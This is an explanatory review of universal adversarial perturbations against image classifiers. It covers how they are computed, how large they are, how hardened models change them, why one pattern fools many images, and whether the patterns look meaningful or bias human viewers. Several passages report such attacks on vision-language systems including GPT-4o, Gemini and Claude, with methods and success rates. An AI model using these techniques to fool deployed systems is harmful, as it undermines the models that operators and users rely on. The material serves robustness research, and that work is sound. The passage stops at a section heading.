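# Whether universal adversarial perturbations carry meaning and can fool people

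## Universal perturbations and two questions about them

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that changes an image classifier's answer on a large share of the images it is added to. At normal strength the pattern is nearly invisible, but with the contrast turned up, some of these patterns resemble a bird, a dog's head or a row of buildings. This raises two questions. Does the resemblance have anything to do with why the pattern works on the classifier? And does the same pattern, at normal strength, make people more likely to answer "bird" or "dog"? Both questions need to be made more precise before they can be tested.

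### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of this research uses, has a list of 1,000. The classifier receives a picture as a row of numbers, with three per pixel for the intensities of red, green and blue. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A neural network turns these into one score per label, called a logit, and the classifier returns the label with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, without changing which is highest.

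The gradient of a logit with respect to the picture is a list of 150,528 slopes. Each slope gives the rate at which the logit rises or falls when one of the picture's numbers goes up slightly. An attacker can follow those slopes. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) set out the simplest procedure: start from a picture $x$, pick a wrong label $a$, compute the gradient of that label's logit $f_a$, and move the picture a small step $\eta$ along it,

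$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta \nabla f_a(z_t), \qquad z_0 = x,$$

until $a$ has the highest logit. No single number moves far. But every number moves in the direction that helps, and 150,528 small contributions to one logit add up. The result is an adversarial example, which lecture notes from MIT define broadly as an input that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave in a way chosen beforehand.

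The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and the original. This procedure yields an image-specific perturbation, which is fitted to the picture it started from. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) describes the trade-off. An image-specific perturbation can exploit the weaknesses of its picture and is usually stronger, but the attacker has to start again for the next picture, whereas a universal perturbation can be reused without extra work. Image-specific perturbations transfer poorly to other pictures. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one of the best image-specific methods to make GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model that can describe pictures, report content from a different picture. The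 perturbations worked on 93.0% of the pictures they were made from, but only 3.3% of the time on new pictures.

### The definition, and how small is small

Write $C(x)$ for the classifier's answer on picture $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the population of pictures and $\delta$ for the pattern. A universal perturbation has to stay within a size limit, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget. An untargeted one only has to change the answer, and a targeted one has to produce a chosen label $t$. Their success rates $\rho$ are

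$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \rho = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \rho = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[C(x+\delta)=t\right].$$

The untargeted rate is also called the fooling rate. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) use the targeted form in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They point out that there is no natural cut-off for how large $\rho$ must be before a pattern counts as universal. The attacker computes $\delta$ from a limited sample of pictures, the base set, and the rate that matters is measured on pictures outside it.

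Both rates can mislead when numbers are compared. The fooling rate counts every changed answer, including those that change from wrong to right. The targeted rate counts every picture that ends up with label $t$, including those that already had it, so with ten equally common classes, a pattern that does nothing has a targeted rate of about 10%.

The subscript $p$ says how to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget is easy to picture, because ε = 4/255 means that no intensity moves by more than 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An ℓ2 budget needs converting. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change per value, and for a 224 × 224 colour picture that square root is about 388. So with pixels running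 from 0 to 1:

- an ℓ2 budget of 6 allows 6/388 ≈ 0.0155 per value, or about 4 of 255 levels;
- an ℓ2 budget of 30 allows 30/388 ≈ 0.077 per value, or about 20 levels.

A change of four levels is hard to notice on most photographs, while a change of twenty usually shows, at least on smooth areas such as sky. These figures are averages, though, and an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker spread the change unevenly. A budget of 6 also allows turning a dozen pixels from black to white and leaving the rest alone, which an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 forbids. The conversion from ℓ2 budget to levels also depends on picture size. On the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, another common collection, an ℓ2 budget of 6 comes to about 28 levels per value.

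### The first universal perturbations, and recent ones

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published 2017) that such patterns exist for ordinary photographs. For each of six ImageNet networks, they computed untargeted patterns from 10,000 training pictures, about ten per class, and added each pattern to the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, none of which had been used to compute it. They limited each pattern's size to 10 in ℓ∞ or 2,000 in ℓ2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 limit is about 7.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 5 levels per value. Both limits are about 4% of the size of an average picture in the same norm.

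| Network | Fooling rate, ℓ∞ budget 10 (pixels 0–255) | Fooling rate, ℓ2 budget 2,000 (pixels 0–255) |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Random noise with the same ℓ2 size as the universal pattern (2,000) changed CaffeNet's answer on only 10% of pictures, so the effect has to come from the pattern's arrangement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the effect to regularities in the classifier's decision boundaries. The patterns also fooled networks they were not computed from. The ℓ∞ pattern for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53% of pictures, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%.

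A network has more than one universal perturbation. Shuffling the order of the training pictures gave five patterns for GoogLeNet that overlapped very little (a normalised inner product of at most 0.1, where identical patterns would score 1). Any description of what a network's universal perturbation looks like therefore covers only one of many. The description of the patterns as "quasi-imperceptible" rests on example pictures in the paper, and nobody tested it on viewers.

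The weakness has outlived the networks of 2016. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, turned to CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with written descriptions and that supply the visual part of many systems that answer questions about images. They computed one untargeted pattern with an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255 from a pool of 64 CLIP encoders and tried it on nine encoders outside the pool. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 63.4% of its original value, averaged over the nine. (This is a different measure from a fooling rate. An encoder that started at 70% accuracy would end near 26%.)

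Universal perturbations can also fool commercial systems. Lu and colleagues used just 20 photographs to compute one pattern for each target picture, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and then added the pattern to other photographs. The attack succeeded on 61.7% of these with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Google's Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Anthropic's Claude. It counted as a success if the model's caption for the perturbed photograph scored above 0.3 for similarity with its caption for the target, which is a low threshold. Only 9.9% of GPT-4o's captions matched all three keywords attached to the target. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are also old by late-2026 standards, but Lu and colleagues tested the attack on later systems too, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

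### Non-robust features and robust classifiers

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of why classifiers respond to things people can barely see, and this explanation shapes the debate about meaning. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. In a task with two labels, $y = \pm 1$, that means $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation by making small changes to the picture. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

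Their main evidence is an experiment in which they perturbed each training picture until an ordinary classifier gave it some other label, then relabelled the picture to match. The whole collection looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on it still did well on normal, correctly labelled test pictures. So image-specific perturbations can carry information about classes in a form that means nothing to a human viewer, and a pattern can change a model's prediction without resembling anything.

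Adversarial training tries to stop classifiers from relying on such features. In place of the loss on the plain picture, it minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version within the budget,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ for its error. In practice the training program attacks the network afresh at every step and teaches it the right label for the attacked picture. The product is a robust classifier, as opposed to an ordinary one.

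Robustness is a matter of degree. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four strong robust ImageNet classifiers trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Their accuracy was 71.0–79.7% on plain pictures and 42.2–62.3% under a strong image-specific attack with the same budget. Protection also tends to be limited to the kind of perturbation used in training. Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The encoders lost 5.9% and 3.0% of their ImageNet accuracy under universal ℓ∞ patterns, but both lost 99.9% under a universal patch, a small area that the attacker can repaint freely.

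### Three things "meaningful" could mean

The statement that a universal perturbation is meaningful runs together three claims, each with its own test.

- **Recognition.** People who see the amplified pattern on its own can say which class it belongs to. The test is to ask people who do not know the answer.
- **Mechanism.** The recognisable part is what moves the model. The test is to remove that part, or keep only that part, and measure the success rate again.
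- **Agreement.** The model and people take the pattern for the same thing. The test is to compare the model's labels with people's.

Perturbations can work without any of the three. Park and colleagues report that image-specific perturbations, the stronger kind, stay unidentifiable even under magnification. In their targeted universal perturbations, however, they could make out dog and cat heads, birds, outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms. This is some support for recognition, but the viewers knew which class each pattern was for.

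People can recognize an object in a perturbation even when that object isn't what fools the classifier. For example, a pattern computed to produce the label "bird" could have a clear bird's head in one corner and fine speckle everywhere else. People and the classifier would both label it "bird". But if blanking out the head doesn't change the success rate, the speckle was fooling the classifier and the head was a by-product.

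Agreement can also fail on its own, and a real pattern may be an example. Huang and colleagues made untargeted patterns from CLIP encoders and thought they looked like buildings. When they added one to the photographs in several collections, a CLIP encoder's most common answer was "jay" on ImageNet (18.0% of pictures) and "cheese factory" on a collection of scenes (30.7%). The encoder was classifying photographs with the pattern on top, not the pattern alone, so the comparison with human viewers is loose, but its answers don't clearly suggest buildings. If the building-like shapes are what disturbs the encoders, which is a separate question, the pattern satisfies mechanism without agreement.

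Robust classifiers can differ from people on pictures that people label fairly consistently, even though adversarial training removes some of the cues that people cannot see. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each made so that two of four robust classifiers strongly favoured different labels, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made with it. The average for each pair is 50% by construction, because every choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures matched people on 67.3% of choices, while one person matched another on 81.3%. The study tested whole generated pictures, not perturbations.

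### Two things "fools people" could mean

Suppose an experimenter takes two copies of a photograph of a vase, adds a faint pattern made for "cat" to one and a control pattern of the same size to the other, and makes viewers choose the copy that looks more like a cat. If the "cat" pattern has no effect, the choices should split evenly. If 540 of 1,000 independent choices go to the "cat" copy, the result is about two and a half standard errors from an even split and unlikely to be luck. A shift in people's choices towards the class the perturbation was made for, measured against a control, is called a perceptual bias. Viewers may show this bias even if all of them would still say the photograph shows a vase.

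In the stronger sense, fooling people means changing the category they see in ordinary viewing. A person with time to look, and no list of options to pick from, calls the vase photograph a cat. This is much closer to what a universal perturbation does to a classifier. People's answers can also change without any shift towards "cat". A pattern strong enough to spoil the photograph might make them call the vase a lamp, or give up. The control matters because any added pattern makes a picture somewhat harder to see.

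A fooling rate of 80% for a network and a choice share of 54% for people therefore measure different things. A classifier must always choose one of its labels, so it cannot output "a vase with faint noise on it".

A meaningful pattern does not necessarily fool people in either sense. In tests of recognition, people see the pattern alone and amplified, while in tests of fooling they see it faintly, on top of a photograph with contents of its own. A pattern that anyone would recognize as a bird at twenty times its normal strength may have no influence at normal strength. Conversely, a perturbation that looks like noise however much it is amplified might still bias people's choices, for instance by slightly sharpening or softening edges already in the photograph. An image-specific perturbation can do that because it is computed for that photograph, whereas a universal one is the same for every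 photograph and so cannot be matched to the edges of any particular one. Most of the experiments on people used image-specific perturbations, and a bias found with those does not establish that universal ones also cause bias.

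## Computing a universal perturbation and choosing its settings

A universal perturbation has to work on many photographs, even though each one alone would need a different change. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues handled this by adding up small steps, one photograph at a time. Many later researchers average over a batch of photographs before each step.

### Adding up minimal steps

The 2017 method starts from a blank pattern, $\delta = 0$, and goes through the base set in order. For each photograph $x_i$:

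1. Add the current pattern. If the classifier's answer already differs from its answer on the plain photograph, go on to the next photograph.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that would alter the answer,
$$r_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x_i + \delta + r) \neq C(x_i).$$
3. Add $r_i$ to the pattern, then project the sum back into the budget, which means replacing it with the nearest pattern that fits.

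After each pass the attacker measures the fooling rate on the base set, and stops once it reaches a threshold chosen beforehand.

Nobody can solve step 2 exactly for a neural network, so the method uses DeepFool, an earlier image-specific attack that treats the decision boundary as flat near the photograph, steps towards it and repeats. Projection clips every value to between −ε and ε under an ℓ∞ budget, and shrinks the whole pattern by one factor under an ℓ2 budget. Either operation can undo part of the change needed to fool the network on earlier photographs, so the method makes several passes. It aims for a pattern that is good enough rather than the smallest or strongest one.

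### Descending the average loss

Park and colleagues use mini-batch projected gradient descent. They choose a target label $t$ and look for the pattern that minimises the average loss towards it,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, t)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p_t,$$

where $f$ gives the logits and $p_t$ is the probability that the softmax assigns to $t$. The loss is zero when the model is certain of $t$ and grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches zero. Each step draws a batch $B$ of photographs from the base set, averages their gradients, moves the pattern downhill by a step size $\eta$ and projects it back into the budget:

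$$\delta \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, t)\right).$$

Their main model was a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad groups, such as bird, feline and truck. They used budgets of 6 in ℓ2 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) or 8/255 in ℓ∞, batches of 128 or 256 photographs, and at most 100 passes. Changing the step size and batch size had little effect on the success rate or the look of the pattern, as long as the step size was reasonable and the run was long enough.

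The untargeted version instead increases the loss on the correct label. That loss has no upper limit, so a pattern that makes the model very wrong about one photograph can score higher than one that makes it slightly wrong about fifty. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) therefore cap the loss for each photograph.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the 2017 method with mini-batch descent, giving each the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, ten passes and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on a 0–255 pixel scale. The 2017 method cut the Inception-V1 network's accuracy on held-out photographs from 69.7% to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds. Mini-batch descent cut it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. The researchers also note that the 2017 method's outer loop is not guaranteed to end.

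### A worked example with three inputs

Take a classifier with the weights $w = (1, -2, 1)$. It computes the score $s = x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. An attacker wants the answer B and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 takes 0.1 off the score, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 takes off 0.2, and lowering $x_3$ by 0.1 takes off another 0.1. The best pattern is therefore

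$$\delta = -\varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(w) = (-0.1,\; +0.1,\; -0.1),$$

and it lowers every score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. Inputs that score 0.1 and 0.3 drop to −0.3 and −0.1 and flip to B. An input that scores 0.7 drops to 0.3 and stays at A. An image-specific attack on that last input would do no better, because it would arrive at the same pattern. In a linear classifier, the best pattern is the same for every input and follows the weights.

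The 2017 method finds this pattern in one pass. The smallest ℓ2 step that brings a score $s$ to zero is $-(s/\|w\|_2^2)\,w$, and here $\|w\|_2^2 = 6$.

| Input's original score | Score with the pattern so far | Pattern after adding the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (−0.017, 0.033, −0.017) |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | (−0.050, 0.100, −0.050) |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | (−0.117, 0.233, −0.117), clipped to (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) |

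In practice, each step goes slightly past zero so the answer changes. If the attacker had asked for a fooling rate above two thirds, the loop would run forever. Gradient descent ends at the same pattern, since the gradient of the score is (1, −2, 1) for every input.

With an ℓ2 budget, the best pattern is $-\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$, which changes the middle input twice as much as the outer ones. The ℓ2 pattern is proportional to the weights, while the ℓ∞ pattern depends only on their signs. In a neural network, the gradient differs between photographs, and averaging the gradients emphasises the directions that many photographs share.

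### Target, norm and budget

A viewer can compare a targeted pattern with its target class, but can look for any of 1,000 classes in an untargeted one and so is more likely to find a resemblance. In practice, though, untargeted patterns tend to push images toward one label. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) made an untargeted pattern that changed the VGG-16 network's answers on 97.4% of ImageNet validation photographs, and the network labelled 90.1% of all the photographs "brain coral". A researcher could ask whether such a pattern looks like brain coral, provided they identify the label before anyone looks at the pattern. Park and colleagues suspect that untargeted patterns resemble targeted ones because they also push images toward one label, but they studied only targeted ones. *Semantic Router* (2025) describes a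 single targeted perturbation that sends images with different content to different targets.

The choice of norm visibly affects the pattern, much as in the three-input example. Park and colleagues found recognisable shapes under both norms, but in the ℓ∞ patterns the rest of the picture was much busier and had a different texture. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change across the picture, so optimisation leaves unhelpful regions faint. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so those regions can fill with strong texture without reducing the change allowed elsewhere.

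Universal perturbations generally need larger budgets than image-specific ones. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on a pixel scale of 0–255, whereas a budget of 2 often lets an untargeted image-specific attack do considerable damage.

### Patterns against segmentation models

An early report of resemblance concerns models that label every pixel of a picture as road, building, person and so on. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used 2,975 street photographs to compute a single pattern meant to make a segmentation model return the same target label map, taken from one street scene, for any photograph. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 (on a 0–255 pixel scale), 91.0% of the pixels in held-out photographs received the target's label. The figure was 60.9% with a budget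 of 2 and 96.3% with 20.

Metzen and colleagues show the pattern for a budget of 20 without amplification. They describe it as highly structured and say the target scene is "fairly easy" to recognise in it. Buildings and fences, for example, appear as mostly horizontal and vertical edges. When they gave the model the pattern alone, it returned a map much like the target. They tentatively suggest that segmentation models tolerate changes in contrast, which lets the pattern's faint structure outweigh the stronger structure of the photograph.

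This is weaker evidence for recognition than it sounds, because Metzen and colleagues knew the target and could compare the pattern with it. The task also encourages a scene-like layout, since the pattern has to make the model predict "building" in one place and "road" in another. A classifier returns one label for the whole picture, so a bird's head in a classifier's pattern would need another explanation.

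The pattern's meaning did not transfer to another model either. On a second segmentation network, PSPNet, the pattern reduced the overlap between the predicted and correct maps from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the predictions overlapped with the target scene's map by only 9.5%.

### Hardened models

Perturbation patterns change considerably when the source model is robust. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019) made models more robust by splitting each training batch into small groups, computing one perturbation per group and training on the perturbed pictures. They then searched for the smallest ℓ∞ budget, on a 0–255 pixel scale, at which a universal attack succeeded.

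- On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the budget needed for 75% misclassification rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy on plain photographs fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.
- On street scenes, the budget needed to impose a target map on 95% of pixels rose from 19.9 to 62.5 with standard adversarial training, and to 111.7 with the shared version.

At 111.7 the pattern clearly showed the target scene and dominated the photograph. The supplement to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* shows the same trend on CIFAR-10. Patterns against the ordinary model looked like fine noise, while those against strongly hardened models were structured and even "object-like". But by then the pattern completely hid the cat in the example photograph, so it could fool people only by covering the image. Mummadi and colleagues say that a person couldn't have classified the photograph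 correctly either.

Mummadi and colleagues argue that the added structure appears because a universal perturbation can't be matched to the edges of any one photograph. It can't weaken those edges, so it has to rely on adding signs of the target. Against a hardened model, these signs have to be strong.

Shafahi and colleagues seem to report the opposite. Their pattern against a hardened AlexNet had little geometric structure compared with their pattern against an ordinary AlexNet. However, they kept the ℓ∞ budget at 10, and the attack on the hardened network mostly failed. It reduced that network's accuracy only from 49.5% to 42.0%, compared with a drop from 56.4% to 3.9% for the ordinary network. Mummadi and colleagues raised the budget until the attack worked. The difference in budgets probably explains much of the disagreement, though the networks and training methods also differed. Park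 and colleagues also raised the budget for a robust model, using an ℓ2 budget of 30 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), five times their usual budget.

The patterns also depend on the model's list of labels. When Park and colleagues retrained their network to tell 60 classes apart instead of ten groups, the patterns for individual kinds of bird became distinct. The researchers could make out the outline of a chicken in one and the neck of an ostrich in another.

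### Generators and data-free methods

An attacker can also train a second network, called a generator, to produce the patterns, or use a method that doesn't need the original training photographs. Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected fooling rates on ImageNet for several methods, all with the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm limited to 10/255.

| Method | Training photographs? | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
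|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | Yes | 78.3% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Generator network (NAG) | Yes | 77.6% | 90.4% | 87.2% |
| Mini-batch descent, label-free loss | Yes | 97.4% | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| Disturbing the network's internal features (Fast Feature Fool) | No | 47.1% | 56.4% | 29.8% |
| Mini-batch descent on artificial jigsaw pictures | No | 89.5% | 87.6% | 65.4% |

Optimizing the label-free loss favors any pattern that changes a photograph's logits when added to it. The jigsaw pictures are random patchworks that imitate the smooth areas and mixed detail of photographs.

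For targeted patterns, *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) replaced the training photographs with unrelated ones and got results comparable to those of methods that use the originals. The replacements need not contain any of the model's classes, which makes them a useful control. If a pattern made from photographs without sea lions still looked like a sea lion, the sea lion must have come from the model. Attackers can also avoid gradients by using evolutionary search, as *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) does.

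Some effective patterns need no computation. Zhang and colleagues (2021) added a plain checkerboard to photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on a 0–1 pixel scale (about 25 of 255 levels), and the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks fell to 25.3%. With uniform noise under the same budget, average accuracy was 67.3%. The pattern's structure evidently helps fool the networks, but a checkerboard doesn't look like any of the things they mistook the photographs for.

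### Rescaling for display

Almost all the published pictures of these patterns are amplified, by varying amounts. Metzen and colleagues multiplied some patterns by four and left another unchanged. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say only that they scaled the pixel values "for visibility". Park and colleagues cut off values more than three standard deviations (σ) from zero, then stretched and shifted the result to fill the range from 0 to 1. In their pictures, zero change appears as mid-grey, −3σ as black and 3σ as full brightness.

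This stretch makes weak and strong patterns look equally vivid. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, a pattern that uses its full ℓ2 budget of 6 (pixels 0–1) has a σ of about 0.0155, so the stretch multiplies it by 1/(6 × 0.0155), or roughly 11. A pattern that uses a budget of 30 is five times as strong but is multiplied by only about 2, so the two have similar contrast on the page. Cutting off the extremes also brings out faint regions, which may contribute little to the attack.

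Rescaling can't be the only reason people see birds and dogs in universal perturbations, because image-specific perturbations with the same ℓ2 budget stay unidentifiable when magnified. A fair display would still state the scaling factor, show the pattern at normal strength, and include random noise of equal norm, processed the same way, for comparison.

Resizing the pattern is a separate problem, especially for anyone who wants to show it to people on a screen. A pattern that Zhang and colleagues (2021) made for VGG-16 at 224 × 224 had a fooling rate of 89.5% at that size but only 64.8% at 280 × 280. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, rotated a standard pattern at random by up to 20 degrees, and none of the rotated copies still fooled the Inception-v3 network on more than 60% of photographs. When they included such rotations in the optimisation, 93.2% of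 the copies did. (Both patterns had an ℓ2 budget of 100 on the network's own normalised pixel scale.)

### Selected examples and failed runs

Park and colleagues show patterns for all ten of their broad ImageNet groups, but for the full 1,000-class ImageNet they say they hand-picked the classes with the most salient patterns. This is a reasonable way to illustrate the patterns, but it can't show how common they are. If only one class in twenty gave a recognisable pattern, there would still be fifty good pictures to choose from. Showing every class, or a random sample, would fix this.

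Overfitting to the base set is easier to detect, because the success rate drops on held-out images. In the 2017 experiments, the drop was at most 2.4 percentage points with 10,000 photographs in the base set. With 500 photographs, the pattern for GoogLeNet fooled it on only a little over 30% of validation photographs. Metzen and colleagues' patterns for erasing pedestrians from street scenes hid nearly all pedestrian pixels in the base set but 92% in held-out photographs. To limit overfitting, they forced the pattern to repeat across the image, so the repetition comes from their method and isn't evidence about the model. The size of the base set also affects how recognisable a pattern is.

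A high fooling rate on held-out images can still mislead if the network is fragile. Testing the network with random noise of equal norm checks for this. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that one kind of random noise changed VGG-16's classification of 42.7% of photographs, far above the 10% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for CaffeNet. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of their noise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a fooling rate of 50% would be about 7 percentage points above the random-noise rate for VGG-16 and 40 points above it for CaffeNet.

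Optimisation can also fail. This happened in some of Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs for bird and cat, and the resulting patterns showed nothing recognisable. Shafahi and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with several optimisers, using an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on a 0–255 pixel scale. Plain gradient descent gave a noisy pattern that left accuracy at 42.6%, while two optimisers that normalise the gradient gave clear geometric shapes and lowered accuracy to about 13–14%. Someone who saw only the noisy pattern might have concluded that this network's universal perturbations have no structure. Reporting the success rate next to each picture would reveal such a failure, as would running the optimisation from several starting points.

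Running the optimisation from several starting points also shows whether a shape is a stable result or an accident of one run. Park and colleagues' patterns for "feline" looked alike whatever the starting point, and a penalty meant to force variety mostly rearranged the same shapes. The normalised inner product can miss this kind of similarity because it compares patterns pixel by pixel, so two copies of the same cat's head in different corners would score close to zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns diverse because pairs of them scored low on this measure.

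## Why one pattern works on most images

Researchers explain universal perturbations in two main ways. The geometric explanation is that decision boundaries, the surfaces in picture space where a classifier's answer switches from one label to another, are similar enough near different photographs that adding the same pattern can move most photographs across a boundary. The feature explanation is that the pattern raises the network's score for some class by more than the photograph's contents can offset. The pattern need not mean anything, even to the network, if the geometric explanation is complete. The feature explanation implies that the pattern does have a meaning for the network, but people may not share it.

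### Boundaries that face the same way

A photograph's smallest image-specific perturbation, $r(x)$, is the shortest path to the nearest decision boundary, so it meets the boundary at a right angle. Its direction, called the normal, therefore shows which way the boundary faces at that point. In a two-label linear classifier, like the three-input example above, all the normals are parallel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how close to parallel the normals are in a deep network.

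In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any given normal, so random noise has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as $r(x)$ to reach the boundary. For most ImageNet photographs, that is an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 (with pixel values from 0 to 255). If the normals were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about that large too, but the one for CaffeNet had a norm of only 2,000.

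To look for the shared directions, they did the following:

1. They computed $r(x)$ for $n$ validation photographs, scaled each one to length 1 and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix,
$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$
2. They took the singular vectors of $N$. The leading singular vector is the direction that the normals, as a group, line up with best. Each later one is the best remaining direction at right angles to those before it.
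3. They drew a random direction from the space spanned by the top 100 singular vectors, scaled it to a norm of 2,000 and added it to photographs they hadn't used in step 1.

A random combination of just 100 directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of the photographs, compared with 10% for a random direction from the whole space of roughly 150,000 dimensions. So those 100 directions account for a good part of the weakness, but not obviously all of it, since the computed pattern reached 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to their algorithm, which searches for the best direction instead of drawing one at random.

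### Flat and curved boundaries

In a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues calculated how much shared normals can explain. Suppose the boundary near each photograph is flat and all the normals lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. A random direction in that subspace has a component of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ along a typical normal, so a step of roughly $\sqrt{m}$ times the distance to the boundary is enough to cross it. With $m = 100$, the step is 10 times that distance, compared with about 390 times for a random direction in the whole space.

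This account has two weaknesses. In deep networks, $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, so the predicted perturbation is too large. Also, when a boundary is flat, a step that moves one photograph towards the boundary moves a photograph on the other side away from it. A single pattern can therefore fool a linear classifier with two equally common labels on only half of the inputs.

Curved boundaries avoid the sign problem. Imagine a boundary one unit above a photograph that bends down towards it, dropping by $\kappa t^2$ at a sideways distance $t$. Moving sideways in either direction reaches the boundary at $t = 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, which is 10 units if $\kappa = 0.01$. If the boundary were flat, moving sideways would never reach it. The paper proves a general version of this. If the boundaries near almost all photographs curve by at least $\kappa$ along most directions of an $m$-dimensional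 subspace, then the subspace contains a universal perturbation no larger than

$$\rho = \kappa^{-1/2} + \kappa^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where the distance to the boundary is 1 and $\delta$ (here a probability, not the pattern) is the tolerated rate of failure. Random vectors from the subspace should work too.

The researchers tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10 pictures. They averaged the curvature of the boundary near 100 training pictures, kept the most strongly curved directions and drew random vectors from the space they span. These vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation pictures at a fifth of the size that random noise would need. The 2017 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training pictures. Random vectors of the same size from the space of normals did clearly worse.

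This is much stronger than the 38% result, but it comes from a small network and 32 × 32 pictures. The evidence for ImageNet consists of cross-sections through the boundary. CaffeNet's boundary curves sharply along a universal perturbation and is nearly flat along random directions. Curved directions found with CaffeNet were mostly also curved for VGG-16, which would help explain why patterns transfer between networks.

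A subspace of directions that fool the network would also explain why retraining gives little protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on photographs that carried patterns from a pool of ten. Before retraining, a pattern fooled the network on 93.7% of photographs. A newly computed pattern fooled it on 76.2% after the first round of retraining and 80.0% after the second.

### Disturbing a hidden layer

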